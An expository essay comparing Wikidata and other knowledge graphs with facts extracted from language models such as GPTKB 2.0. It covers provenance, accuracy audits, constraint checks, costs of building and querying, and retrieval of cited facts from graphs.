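GPTKB 2.0 makes part of GPT-5.1's knowledge far easier to refer to. Munich, for example, has a page with its own number, and anyone can query the whole graph in SPARQL or download it. A writer can cite a particular triple and the file that contains it.

The two papers on GPTKB 2.0 seem to conflict on provenance. In the paper on the website, Hu and colleagues promise provenance for every fact, but in the paper on the method, they list as a limitation that no triple has references or provenance. The website's records document the extraction, including the merge decisions and the chain of triples that led from Vannevar Bush to Munich. In PROV's terms, they describe the activity and the agent that produced a triple, but they lack the relation "was derived from", which links a Wikidata statement to its reference.

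A reader can therefore trace the triple "Munich, mayor, Dieter Reiter" only as far as a prompt to GPT-5.1. Finding the texts behind the answer would require the model's training data, which OpenAI has not published. Hu and colleagues consider it possible but difficult to have a program search the web for a page that supports each of the 38.4 million triples.

More than a third of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 are missing from Wikidata, so Wikidata editors may be tempted to take new statements from it. Until someone adds references to GPTKB, its format makes this risky, because an editor could copy a triple into Wikidata and give its GPTKB page as the reference URL. The statement would then count as referenced, but the reference would show only that GPT-5.1 had once produced it.

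## Checking what each store holds

Before copying a triple from GPTKB into Wikidata, an editor would want to know how often such triples are true, and readers can ask the same about the statements already in Wikidata. Anyone can count the statements in an open graph, check a sample by hand and test all of them against rules. A model's weights contain no list of statements, so an auditor has to question the model or audit a graph extracted from it.

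### Counting and sampling a graph

Some checks take a single query. This one counts the items that Wikidata classes directly as a city (Q515) but that have no head of government:

```
SELECT (COUNT(?city) AS ?cities) WHERE {
  ?city wdt:P31 wd:Q515 .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?city wdt:P6 ?mayor }
}
```

The count measures completeness only roughly, because some of these cities may have no mayor, while others have one whom nobody has entered.

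No query can show whether a statement is true, so people compare a random sample with outside sources. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes the usual approach. Each sampled triple scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the average is an estimate for the whole graph. If a share p of n sampled triples is correct, the true share probably lies within

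p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If 190 of 200 sampled triples are correct, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 95 per cent, plus or minus 3 points. The formula does not include the size of the graph, so a sample of 200 works about as well for 40 million triples as for 400,000. *KGEval* (2016) reduces the work further by using connections between facts. In its example, people judge three of eight statements, and the program infers enough about the others to estimate the accuracy of all eight.

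*A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) cites accuracy estimates of over 95 per cent for YAGO2, a graph built automatically from Wikipedia and other sources, and 99 per cent for Freebase, a large graph that has since closed. Both estimates are more than ten years old. The closest figure for Wikidata comes from Amaral and colleagues, who found that 91.7 per cent of the working references they checked supported their statements. That figure excludes statements without a reference.

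### Testing statements against rules

SHACL is a standard language for writing rules about graphs. As *A Review of SHACL* (2021) explains, a program checks a graph against a set of rules and returns a report listing every violation. *Linked Open Data Validity* (2019) tests the rules that a city has at most one mayor and that nothing can be both a person and a cat. Its test data included Stubbs, a cat listed as a mayor, and the report showed two violations. For Wikidata, the one-mayor rule would have to ignore former mayors.

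Wikidata has its own rules, called property constraints, which editors mark as mandatory, normal or suggested. In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) checked the whole graph against several kinds of constraint. The table shows the percentage of statements that broke them.

| Rule | Mandatory | Normal | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject has a permitted type | 0.08 | 0.76 | 20.29 |
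| The item also has another required statement | 0.02 | 0.82 | 8.01 |
| The inverse statement exists | 1.99 | 2.79 | 4.55 |
| A symmetric statement exists in both directions | 0.56 | 1.25 | 6.55 |

A statement can violate a rule and still be true. If Wikidata lists B as A's spouse but not A as B's, either the second statement is missing or the first is wrong, and the rule cannot show which. Sometimes the rule is at fault. The property "towards" was meant for transport stops, and all 64 of its statements broke the rule on types. In 28, editors had used it for the direction of blood flow in a vein. Violations are still a useful warning. Among deleted statements covered by a mandatory rule on subject types, a third had broken it.

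By 2026 Wikidata had about six million violations of its type rules, according to *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026). Many of the statements that break these rules are true. One example is the statement that Max, classed as an "individual animal", is notable for the film *The Mask*. The rule allowed notable works for animal actors but not for the broader class of individual animals. Part of the problem is Wikidata's hierarchy of classes, in which a film counted as a kind of "condition" because someone had classed video works under a recording technique. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) confirmed similar errors in specific domains.

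Peng and colleagues had three language models check the links between classes. They also simplified the rules and removed every statement that still broke one. This excluded 7 per cent of about 450 million facts, which is not an error rate, because a fact could fail if its subject had no type. The models checked only one link at a time, and they accepted each step in a chain that implies a book is a kind of state. *SQuIREL* (2026) cites work showing that bulk fixes to Wikidata may have harmful side effects.

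*Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026) compared the types in about 600,000 DBpedia triples with those that each property expects. Such a check can catch errors like a triple that gave Baghdad as a man's occupation. For 1,000 random entities, an average of 86 per cent of triples contained no contradiction, but only 43 per cent could be confirmed as having the right types. For 1,000 important topics, the share that could be confirmed was 13 per cent.

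The figures are low mostly because many DBpedia properties do not specify what kind of subject or object they should have, which leaves nothing to check. The averages also give each topic equal weight, so topics such as technology, where no triples passed, lower the averages. In geography, 49 per cent passed. Passing is also weak evidence of truth. "Munich, head of government, Dieter Reiter" has a city and a person in the right places, so it would pass a type check even if it were out of date.

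### GPT-4.1's triples

The traditional way to test a model is to turn known triples into questions. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) did this for 134 kinds of property, and people checked 2,000 of the 15,000 questions. The models of 2023 recalled facts about popular things far better than about obscure ones. Such a test gives a clear score but has the availability bias that extracted graphs are meant to avoid.

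Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) audited GPTKB v1.5, the graph extracted from GPT-4.1, in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. They sampled 100 triples from each layer of the extraction. For each triple, a program searched the web for the subject and object together and passed the first five snippets to Llama 3.1 70B, which judged whether the triple was true, plausible or false.

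The judge rated 75 per cent of the triples true and a further 5.5 per cent plausible. Accuracy hardly changed between layers, although entities in the later layers were less likely to be in Wikidata. GPT-4.1 scores 90.2 per cent on MMLU, but that is a multiple-choice test on topics its designers chose.

To find out what went wrong, Ghosh and colleagues checked triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct:

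| Problem | Triples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 32 | William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th district |
| Obscure, ambiguous or non-existent subject | 9 | A British officer named John Stewart who died in 1811 |
| Doubtful relation | 9 | A film database number given as a television series' "method" |

Most of the errors therefore concerned real subjects. The wrong objects were often related to the right ones, which makes them hard to notice. The doubtful relations probably came from the program that merged relation names, so not every error in the graph came from the model.

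The share of true triples varied by subject area, from 67.5 per cent for sports to 75.7 per cent for locations. Politics had the highest share of false triples, 27.3 per cent, and no merely plausible ones. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this mirrors polarised political debate. A simpler explanation is a small sample, since 3 false triples out of 11 would give 27.3 per cent.

### Marriages that run one way

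Some errors show up without outside evidence. If A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling, but GPTKB v1.5 contained both directions for only 23 per cent of "sibling" triples and 16 per cent of "spouse" triples. In the Wikidata study, about 98 per cent of statements with symmetric properties had a matching reverse statement. That figure covers many properties besides marriage, and a program can easily add missing reverse statements.

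The gaps might mean that the extraction stopped too early. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages recorded in one direction and prompted GPT-4.1 for the other. It supplied the missing spouse in 9 per cent of cases, returned nothing in 13 per cent and gave wrong answers in the rest. They conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric, but the test required it to recall a name. The result fits the reversal curse. Some of the original triples were probably also false, leaving no correct spouse to supply.

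Names caused further inconsistencies. In more than 4,000 family triples, a fictional character turned into a real person or the reverse. For example, the Eliza Hamilton of the musical *Hamilton* became the historical Eliza Hamilton when the program ran a query about her. At least 2 per cent of the entities were duplicates of other entities under a different name.

### Why GPTKB 2.0 scores higher

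GPTKB 2.0, extracted from GPT-5.1, appears far more accurate. One author checked 200 random triples against web sources and judged 94.5 per cent true, 2.5 per cent plausible, 1 per cent implausible and 2 per cent false. By the formula above, the share of true triples probably lies between 91 and 98 per cent. A second author checked 100 of the same triples and judged 90 per cent true. The two authors agreed on 90 of those 100.

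Hu and colleagues also report other tests of triples from GPT-5.1, and the results depend heavily on who judged the triples and what the judge could see. In the "bare" tests, the judge apparently saw the triple without a description of its subject. We therefore can't safely conclude that GPT-5.1 makes a fifth as many errors as GPT-4.1.

| Model that produced the triples | Judge | Evidence | Judged true |
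|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 70B | Fixed web search | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | Llama 4 Scout | Fixed web search, bare triple | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own web searches, bare triple | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own web searches, bare triple | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.1, pilot | Person | No description of the subject | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Language model | Web searches and description | 92.8% |
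| GPT-5.1 | Person | Web sources and description | 94.5% |

The test with Llama 4 Scout is the closest match to the audit of GPTKB v1.5, and the gap between those two is 5 points instead of nearly 20. They still used different judges and drew their samples differently, so comparing them cannot show how much the model itself improved.

The description in GPTKB 2.0 distinguishes things that share a name, so a judge can tell which John Martin a triple is about. GPTKB v1.5 has only the name, and a search for it may return pages about somebody else. But the description also comes from a GPT model, and a judge may accept a triple merely because it agrees with the description. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The pilot's 83.5 per cent may therefore be too low, and 94.5 per cent too high.

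The judges also differed in how they separated "false" from "unproven". On the bare task, Llama 4 Scout labelled 19.9 per cent of the triples false and none plausible, while Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 1.7 per cent false and 19.2 per cent plausible. An error rate from a single judge can therefore depend mostly on how that judge treats missing evidence.

### Claims that the evidence leaves open

A claim's absence from a graph is poor evidence that it is false. *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity* (2023) found that DBpedia could not confirm 20.9 per cent of ChatGPT's correct facts. A larger collection of linked data still left 14.7 per cent unconfirmed. Hu and colleagues searched the web for GPTKB 2.0 entities that Wikidata lacks and could verify 90.5 per cent of those they checked. One they could not verify was "God and Fatherland", supposedly the English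 motto of the Colombian Air Force.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) treats unverifiable claims as a separate category from refuted ones. In the study, GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from its weights, following links from one article to the next. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, then extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample, compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject, and marked each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. For subjects without a Wikipedia article, it used pages from 133 selected websites.

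| Articles | Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the start | Wikipedia | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links | Wikipedia | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links | Wikipedia | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample, subjects not in Wikipedia | Selected websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The random sample had 1,000 articles, but the figure of 68.4 per cent applies only to the 567 whose subjects Wikipedia covered. If the judge's verdicts are correct, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68.4 to 98.8 per cent, depending on how many of the unverifiable claims are true.

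A judge can refute a claim only if the evidence contradicts it, and a short Wikipedia article contradicts very little. The refuted share stays low at every distance, but this does not establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model does not make more false claims about obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), their paper on the LLMpedia website, more cautiously states that the unverifiable claims may be either obscure knowledge or plausible inventions.

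The website also has an example in which better evidence supported more claims. Of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four and left six open, and the selected websites supported five of those six. The choice of evidence may also explain why accuracy fell with distance in LLMpedia but not in GPTKB v1.5. Saeed and Razniewski searched only for the subject, so that the claim could not influence what they found. Ghosh and colleagues searched for the subject and object together. This is more likely to find the relevant page, but also more likely to find pages that mention both for some other reason.

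Even a careful web search finds more evidence about well-known subjects. Of the 433 subjects in the random sample that were missing from Wikipedia, 28.2 per cent had no usable page on the selected websites, so the last row of the table leaves them out. These are probably the most obscure subjects, and the ones a reader would most need to check.

A person reviewed 99 of GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts, 33 each of "supported", "unverifiable" and "refuted". The reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the "supported" and "unverifiable" verdicts. The "refuted" verdicts were less reliable, since the reviewer judged only 24 of all 99 claims to be refuted.

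### How much a model leaves out

A model could score well on accuracy alone by stating one safe fact and stopping, so in *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski also measured completeness. They chose 10,000 random subjects from Wikipedia and collected each subject's article and up to 20 web pages. They prompted 20 models to write everything they could about a sample of 500 subjects. Precision is the share of a model's triples that the collected texts support. Recall is the share of triples from Wikipedia and the web snippets that follow from what the model wrote.

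| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 24.6% |

No model reached a recall of 35 per cent. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, had the highest precision of all 20 models because it wrote little and kept to safe statements, but it left out more than nine tenths of the reference facts.

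Low recall does not prove that the facts are missing from the weights. When Claude Opus 4.6 had more time to reason, it wrote 23 triples per subject instead of 11, and its recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, far more often than for any other kind of subject. Giordano and Razniewski attribute this to deliberate caution about people. GPT-5.2's recall was 13.5 per cent, lower than that of the versions just before and after it. This dip is more likely to come from a change in how readily the model answers than from a loss and recovery of knowledge.

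The test also included 100 things that do not exist, such as the Dresden underground and the "National Archive of Future Events". The right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 wrote triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. A graph extracted from a model that does this can contain detailed entries on imaginary things, and checks against the graph's internal rules may not detect them.

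Giordano and Razniewski tested their judge, a Gemma 4 model, more thoroughly than most. It agreed with people on 80 per cent of 200 verdicts. It accepted 91.5 per cent of triples taken from Wikipedia, so a model that copied Wikipedia perfectly would lose more than eight points. When they replaced the triples' objects with wrong ones, it accepted only 2.2 per cent. Its mistakes therefore mostly understate models' accuracy.

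Limited evidence has the same effect. Twenty web pages contained on average only 41 per cent of the information in 200 pages, so a model could lose points for a true statement found only in the other 180. The ranking of models is more reliable than the percentages, because every model was checked against the same texts.

### Who and what the stores cover

A store can be accurate and still give a distorted picture of the world. In GPTKB v1.5, 196,000 triples give someone's gender as female and 168,000 as male, a ratio of 1.16 women to each man. GPTKB 2.0 has 34,000 women and 70,000 men, a ratio of about 0.49. Ghosh and colleagues cite a ratio of about 0.2 for Wikidata.

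They interpret the first ratio as a sign that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to counteract gender bias. But only about 22 per cent of the people in GPTKB v1.5 have a recorded gender, and the model may have stated gender more often when it seemed worth mentioning. Without such selective labelling, it is hard to explain why women outnumber men by three to one among politicians with a recorded gender. The reversal in GPTKB 2.0 may therefore come from a change in which people the model labels, not in which people it covers. Checking this would require determining the gender of a random sample of people in both graphs, including those without a label.

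The bias towards English-speaking countries is clearer. Americans account for 31.5 per cent of the nationalities in GPTKB v1.5 and Chinese people for about 1 per cent, although Americans make up 4.3 per cent of the world's population. A query on GPTKB 2.0 returns 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China. Ghosh and colleagues found no strong political slant in the facts about American politicians. Positive facts, such as awards, were almost equally common for Democrats and Republicans, at about 0.36 per politician.

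Wikidata is uneven in a different way because bots have imported whole catalogues. Scholarly articles make up 38 per cent of its items, people 10 per cent and astronomical objects 7 per cent. In GPTKB v1.5, people are the largest group, at 19 per cent, followed by films and companies. A query can show these imbalances in either graph, and anyone can repeat it.

Bias in wording is harder to count. Saeed and Razniewski had models write about Dutch colonialism in Southeast Asia from left-leaning, conservative and neutral points of view. The left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" more often, while the conservative ones covered development more. Their factual precision differed by at most 3.6 points, so checking the claims one by one would have missed most of the difference.

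## What it costs to build, query and maintain each store

Hu and colleagues could judge 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 by hand, but paying people to judge all 38.4 million would cost far more than the extraction did. The cost of a store has four parts: creating it, retrieving one fact, retrieving all facts of a kind, and keeping it current. A store can be cheap in one part and expensive in another.

### The price of a triple

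Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimated what it had cost to build existing graphs. Specialists have written Cyc, a collection of common-sense facts and rules, by hand since 1984. He put its cost at about $120 million, or $5.71 for each of its 21 million statements. He had no such total for Freebase, so he assumed that adding a statement takes as long as writing a sentence for Wikipedia, which comes to $2.25 at the US minimum wage. For graphs built by programs, he estimated the cost of writing the software at roughly 1 to 15 cents per statement.

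Extracting triples from a model looks far cheaper. In the last three rows, the cost per triple is what Hu and colleagues paid for model calls divided by the number of triples they got.

| Graph | Method | Cost per million triples | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Specialists, by hand | $5.7 million | – |
| Freebase | Mostly by hand, as assumed | $2.3 million | – |
| DBpedia, YAGO and similar | Programs | $10,000 to $150,000 | – |
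| GPTKB | Extraction from GPT-4o-mini | $35 | 27 hours |
| GPTKB v1.5 | Extraction from GPT-4.1 | $141 | 18 days |
| GPTKB 2.0 | Extraction from GPT-5.1 | $182 | 70 days |

The total bills were about $3,500, $14,136 and $6,992. GPTKB 2.0 took longest to build because the process included disambiguation, or working out which thing each name refers to. It took 47.7 million model calls, or 1.24 per triple. About a million of these prompted GPT-5.1 for facts, but they made up 59.5 per cent of the bill because that model is expensive and its answers were long. In a smaller test on ancient Babylon, Giordano and colleagues found that disambiguation raised the number of calls per triple from 0.27 to 2.32 and the running time from 42 minutes to almost four and a half hours. In a large graph, the program can reuse earlier decisions about common names, so the average cost per thing fell from 1.5 cents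 to 0.8 over the first 500,000 things in GPTKB 2.0.

These prices leave out the cost of training the model, which OpenAI has not published for GPT-5.1. In December 2024, DeepSeek estimated that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, not counting research and failed attempts. Spread over 38.4 million triples, that would add 15 cents to each. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, which would add at least $2.60 per triple, about the cost of a handwritten statement. Charging the full amount to the triples overstates their cost, because nobody trains a model just to extract a graph from it. However, software-based estimates for automatically built graphs such as DBpedia and YAGO also leave out the hours that Wikipedia's authors spent writing the articles these graphs take their facts from.

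The prices also leave out checking. If we assume that one web search per triple costs half a cent and that having a model read the results costs another tenth of a cent, checking GPTKB 2.0 would cost about $231,000, or 33 times as much as extracting it. Extraction and checking together would cost 0.62 cents per triple, not far below the cheapest automatic graphs, so most of the price advantage comes from leaving the triples unchecked. If a person did the checking instead, at two minutes per triple and $15 an hour, it would cost about $19 million.

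### Getting one fact

In *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries*, Patel-Schneider measured how long lookups take. He loaded all of Wikidata as of October 2024, about 20 billion triples in its full format, onto a single machine with a desktop processor and 192 gigabytes of memory. He ran 298 queries from the logs of Wikidata's public query service. The median query took 103 milliseconds with QLever, the fastest engine, and 511 milliseconds with Blazegraph, the engine behind the public service.

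Wikidata doesn't charge for queries, but the server that answers them costs money to run. The first two rows below assume that the server rents for $200 a month, draws 200 watts and handles one query at a time. The prices for model calls come from the bill for GPTKB 2.0.

| Request | Time | Price | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph query, median | 0.1 seconds | 0.0008 cents | 0.006 watt-hours |
| Graph query, mean | 4.6 seconds | 0.035 cents | 0.25 watt-hours |
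| Short call to GPT-5-mini | – | 0.005 cents | – |
| Call to GPT-5.1 with an answer of about 800 tokens | – | 0.4 cents | – |
| Median text prompt to Google's Gemini | – | – | 0.24 watt-hours |

Google published the last figure in August 2025, and it includes cooling and idle machines, which the estimates for the graph leave out. The model prices match OpenAI's half-price rate for batch work, so an immediate answer would cost about twice as much. The bill doesn't show how long a single call takes, but on the shared local models that Giordano and colleagues used, a run completed 45 to 61 calls a minute, or roughly one a second.

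A simple lookup, such as the query for Munich's mayor, is therefore cheaper than even a short model call, and probably uses much less energy than a typical chatbot prompt. But a few heavy queries take minutes, so the estimated energy per query, averaged over Patel-Schneider's 298 queries, is about the same as for a Gemini prompt. The lookup's advantage also depends on the machine being busy, because the machine costs the same $200 even if it answers only ten questions a day.

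For most people, writing a query costs more than running it. Someone who spends five hours learning SPARQL, and whose time is worth $15 an hour, has spent $75 worth of time. If that person asks only ten questions, each one costs $7.50 in learning time, plus the cost of running it.

A model can write the query instead. *Introducing Quagga Agent* (Romanello and Singh, 2026) describes a tool for graphs in the humanities and social sciences that picks the relevant graph, explores its schema and returns both the answer and the query. It builds on more than 250 pairs of questions and queries that 47 people contributed. Other systems let the model explore the graph step by step rather than write a single query. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Langlais (2026) tested two models this way on 100 questions, some of which required following several relations. The models answered 49 and 60 correctly with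 ordinary tools, and 61 and 74 with software that kept large results out of the prompt and let the models process them in code.

Either method needs at least one model call, and usually several, on top of the lookups, so the graph is no longer the cheaper option. For the extra cost, the reader gets a record of the queries that they can inspect and rerun.

### Getting every fact of a kind

To list everyone born in Munich who has been mayor of a city, a user of Wikidata needs one query:

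```
SELECT DISTINCT ?mayor WHERE {
  ?mayor wdt:P19 wd:Q1726 .
  ?city p:P6/ps:P6 ?mayor .
  ?city wdt:P31/wdt:P279* wd:Q515 .
}
```

The first pattern selects people whose place of birth (P19) is Munich. The second finds the places they have governed, now or in the past, and the third keeps only places that Wikidata classes as cities, directly or through a subclass. The engine goes through every matching statement, so the list includes everyone whom the graph records in this form, but it can miss mayors whom no editor has entered.

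A model prompted for the same list has no way to check whether its answer is complete. Hogan and colleagues asked one for the European Fellows of the ACM, an international society of computer scientists. It searched the web and gave five correct names, but added none when they insisted on a complete list. The society's website listed 201. For Latin America it gave three names, none of which were among the four on the official list. The test dates from early 2025, and a current model with web access might well find the right page and copy all 201 names, but the complete list would then come from the website rather than the weights.

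Another approach is to take names from an outside source and ask the model about each one. Suppose a program has a list of 100,000 past and present mayors, of whom 500 were born in Munich. Asking for every birthplace would cost only about $5 at the price of a short call. If the model recognises 80 per cent of those born in Munich but wrongly answers "Munich" for 1 per cent of the others, the resulting list would have 400 correct names and about 1,000 wrong ones. Even this low error rate would make most of the list wrong, because so few mayors come from any one city.

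Extracting GPTKB v1.5 from GPT-4.1 cost $14,136, after which each count took only a little computing time. With one query, Hu and colleagues counted 1,077,803 things that GPT-4.1 had classed as persons and 120,497 that it had classed as films. These counts reflect the errors in the triples and exclude anything the extraction didn't reach.

Queries that ask for lists or counts can also be hard for a graph database to answer. Public query services usually stop a query after a minute. Under that limit, 37 of Patel-Schneider's 298 queries returned an error or timed out on Blazegraph, compared with 7 on QLever.

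### Keeping Wikidata's query service running

The Wikimedia Foundation launched Wikidata's query service on the Blazegraph engine in 2015. Amazon later hired Blazegraph's developers, and nobody has maintained the software properly since. By 2025 Blazegraph could barely hold Wikidata's data. Patel-Schneider needed more than ten days to load it, after a first attempt failed, while QLever took about four and a half hours. Wikidata's 2026 proposal, *New Database Backend for WDQS*, reports roughly one incident a week serious enough to affect the service's reliability targets.

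To gain time, the Foundation divided the graph. Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen, in *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph*, give the sizes of the two parts:

| Graph | Items | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly articles | 45 million | 8.7 billion |
| Everything else | 77 million | 8.4 billion |

Editors still work on a single Wikidata, but anyone who needs data from both parts has to join two endpoints with `SERVICE`. This makes some statements harder to trace, because when a reference uses "stated in" to point to a journal article, the statement is in the main graph and the article's title and date are in the scholarly one. The Foundation kept an endpoint with the whole graph for a transition period and switched it off on 20 January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)*. It left a 1.3-terabyte copy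 of the database available to download until the end of March.

Volunteers did much of the work of adapting. Scholia, a website that builds profiles of researchers and topics from Wikidata, had to change about 400 queries. Its team moved to a copy of the full graph that the University of Freiburg hosts on QLever, although chem-bla-ics' *Rescuing Scholia* warned that this copy might be updated less often than the official service. Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, argues that the greater loss was the growth Wikidata missed by turning away new contributors, partner institutions and large data projects for ten years. Bluerasberry is on the Scholia team and declares a conflict of interest, and nobody can measure this loss. But the Foundation also says in its own proposal that Blazegraph cannot meet Wikidata's targets for growth.

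The proposal recommends replacing Blazegraph with QLever, and the Foundation plans to finish the move by summer 2027. Many existing queries will need rewriting because they rely on features that only Blazegraph has. Wikimedia Phabricator lists separate guides for rewriting queries that use Blazegraph's functions for labels, maps and searches. Maintenance could also become a problem again with QLever. A reader commenting on Bluerasberry's article counted only about five reasonably active contributors to it, most of them apparently from one university group.

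Users who can't wait can run their own copy. *Getting and hosting your own copy of Wikidata* divides what this requires into infrastructure and the effort of obtaining, hosting and updating the data. The hardware can be modest, as Patel-Schneider's was, but the copy starts to go out of date as soon as the download ends.

These bills leave out the volunteers' time. According to Hogan and colleagues, tens of thousands of people are active on Wikidata in a month. If 20,000 of them each gave one hour a month, their work would be worth $3.6 million a year at $15 an hour. The true figure could be several times higher, and a company that wanted to maintain a similar graph with paid staff would have to pay it.

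### Retraining a model or repeating an extraction

At the same wage, an edit that takes five minutes, such as entering Munich's new mayor, costs $1.25. The $5.6 million for DeepSeek's final training run would pay for almost 4.5 million such edits. Retraining does much more than update facts, and it can pick up thousands of changes that no editor has entered. But a developer can't retrain a model to update only the mayor for $1.25, and editing the weights directly, which is cheaper than retraining, becomes unreliable as edits accumulate.

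Updating an extracted graph means repeating the extraction with a newer model. For GPTKB 2.0, that would cost another $7,000 at the same prices and take 70 days. Three runs would cost $21,000 and would help separate stable triples from accidental ones. Companies now replace their leading models within months, so a newer model could replace the one being used before a 70-day run finishes.

Smaller extractions are much easier to repeat. Giordano and Razniewski paid OpenAI about $80 for some sixty runs on narrow topics, including trial runs, which is little more than a dollar each. The largest run by Giordano and colleagues, on Germany, used a model on local hardware, so it had no per-call fees, but it took 6.3 days. Checking its 223,237 triples at the assumed 0.6 cents each would cost about $1,300.

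## Letting a model answer from a graph

A company that wants its chatbot to name Munich's current mayor can leave the fact in a knowledge graph and have the model retrieve it, without retraining the model or repeating an extraction. Users can then ask in plain language and still get the reference that an editor attached to the statement, provided that every step between the graph and the answer preserves it.

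### From identifier to cited answer

Langlais and colleagues gave models 13 functions for exploring Wikidata. To answer "Who is the mayor of Munich, and what is the source?", a model could use five of them, roughly like this:

1. `search_entity` finds the items called "Munich". The model picks the city, Q1726, over Spielberg's film.
2. `search_property` finds P6, "head of government".
3. `claims` returns the value of P6 that has preferred rank for Q1726, which is Q123754669, with the start date 1 May 2026.
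4. `references` returns the sources recorded for the statement, such as the address of Schultejans's report.
5. `name` turns Q123754669 into "Dominik Krause", and the model writes a sentence with the name and the link.

A model that skips the fourth step still gets the right name but has no source for it, because `claims` doesn't return references. Langlais and colleagues scored only the answers, so a model could get full marks without calling `references`.

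The software rejects any identifier that appears in neither the question nor an earlier result. Even if a model learned Munich's identifier in training, it therefore has to look it up, and the log shows where the identifier came from. The final answer has no similar check, so the model can include a name that it never retrieved.

A full citation needs the version of the graph as well as the statement. Langlais and colleagues used a copy of Wikidata from February 2026, when Reiter was still mayor. On that copy, the same steps would lead to Reiter, possibly with a good reference.

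### Three ways to consult the graph

Systems differ in how much of the searching they leave to the model.

| Design | What preserves the source | Where the source can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a SPARQL query | Anyone can rerun the query and look up the triples it used | The query leaves out references or answers a slightly different question |
| A program copies part of the graph into the prompt | The model can cite numbered triples | The program drops triples, identifiers or references |
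| The model explores the graph step by step | The log records each step | The log is too long to read, or the model answers from memory |

Many systems combine these designs. In *Graf von Data*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth describe an agent that explores a graph with three actions, "search", "describe" and "query", to write a SPARQL query. Asked for Munich's mayor, it might write the one-line query that uses `wdt:P6`. That query is correct and easy to rerun, but it skips the reference, so a developer who wants sources has to make the model query the statement node instead.

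When a program copies triples into the prompt, it can number them and later match "triple 14" to the original statement, but the copying can remove information. In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026), a program stripped the first part of each URI in triples from DBpedia and replaced underscores with spaces, and GPT-4.1-mini then selected the relevant triples. This made the triples easier to read but removed their full identifiers. DBpedia also has no references for individual statements, so a reader who follows a cited triple back to the graph can't find the source of the fact there.

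The choice of triples also affects the answers, and giving a model more of them does not necessarily help. Upadhyay and colleagues trained BERT to judge claims from the triples around the entities each claim mentions. It was right 52.7 per cent of the time with as many triples as fitted into its input, 73.5 per cent with ten chosen at random, and 78.9 per cent with ten selected by GPT-4.1-mini.

For questions that require several steps, the model can propose a path through the graph. Dell'Oro's master's thesis, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, compared three such methods on 1,462 questions. With Reasoning on Graphs, a model proposes a chain of relations, such as "head of government, member of political party", and a program follows it from a starting point such as Munich. About 16 per cent of the proposed chains did not exist in the graph. Graph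 Constrained Reasoning prevents this by listing the real paths in advance and letting the model write only tokens that continue one of them.

The third method, Think on Graph, lets the model choose each step as it goes. If it reaches the maximum number of steps without enough information, it is instructed to answer from memory. That answer has no source in the graph, and users won't know this unless the software labels it. In Dell'Oro's tests, Think on Graph produced no path for 77 per cent of the questions with GPT-4.1-nano and 50 per cent with GPT-4.1.

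### How much the graph improves answers

Upadhyay and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models on 300 claims that DBpedia either supports or refutes. One prompt contained only the claim. The other added ten worked examples and all the triples one step away from the things mentioned in the claim. With the second prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 71.67 to 84.33 per cent, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 74.67 to 84.00 per cent. Some of the gain may come from the worked examples rather than the triples.

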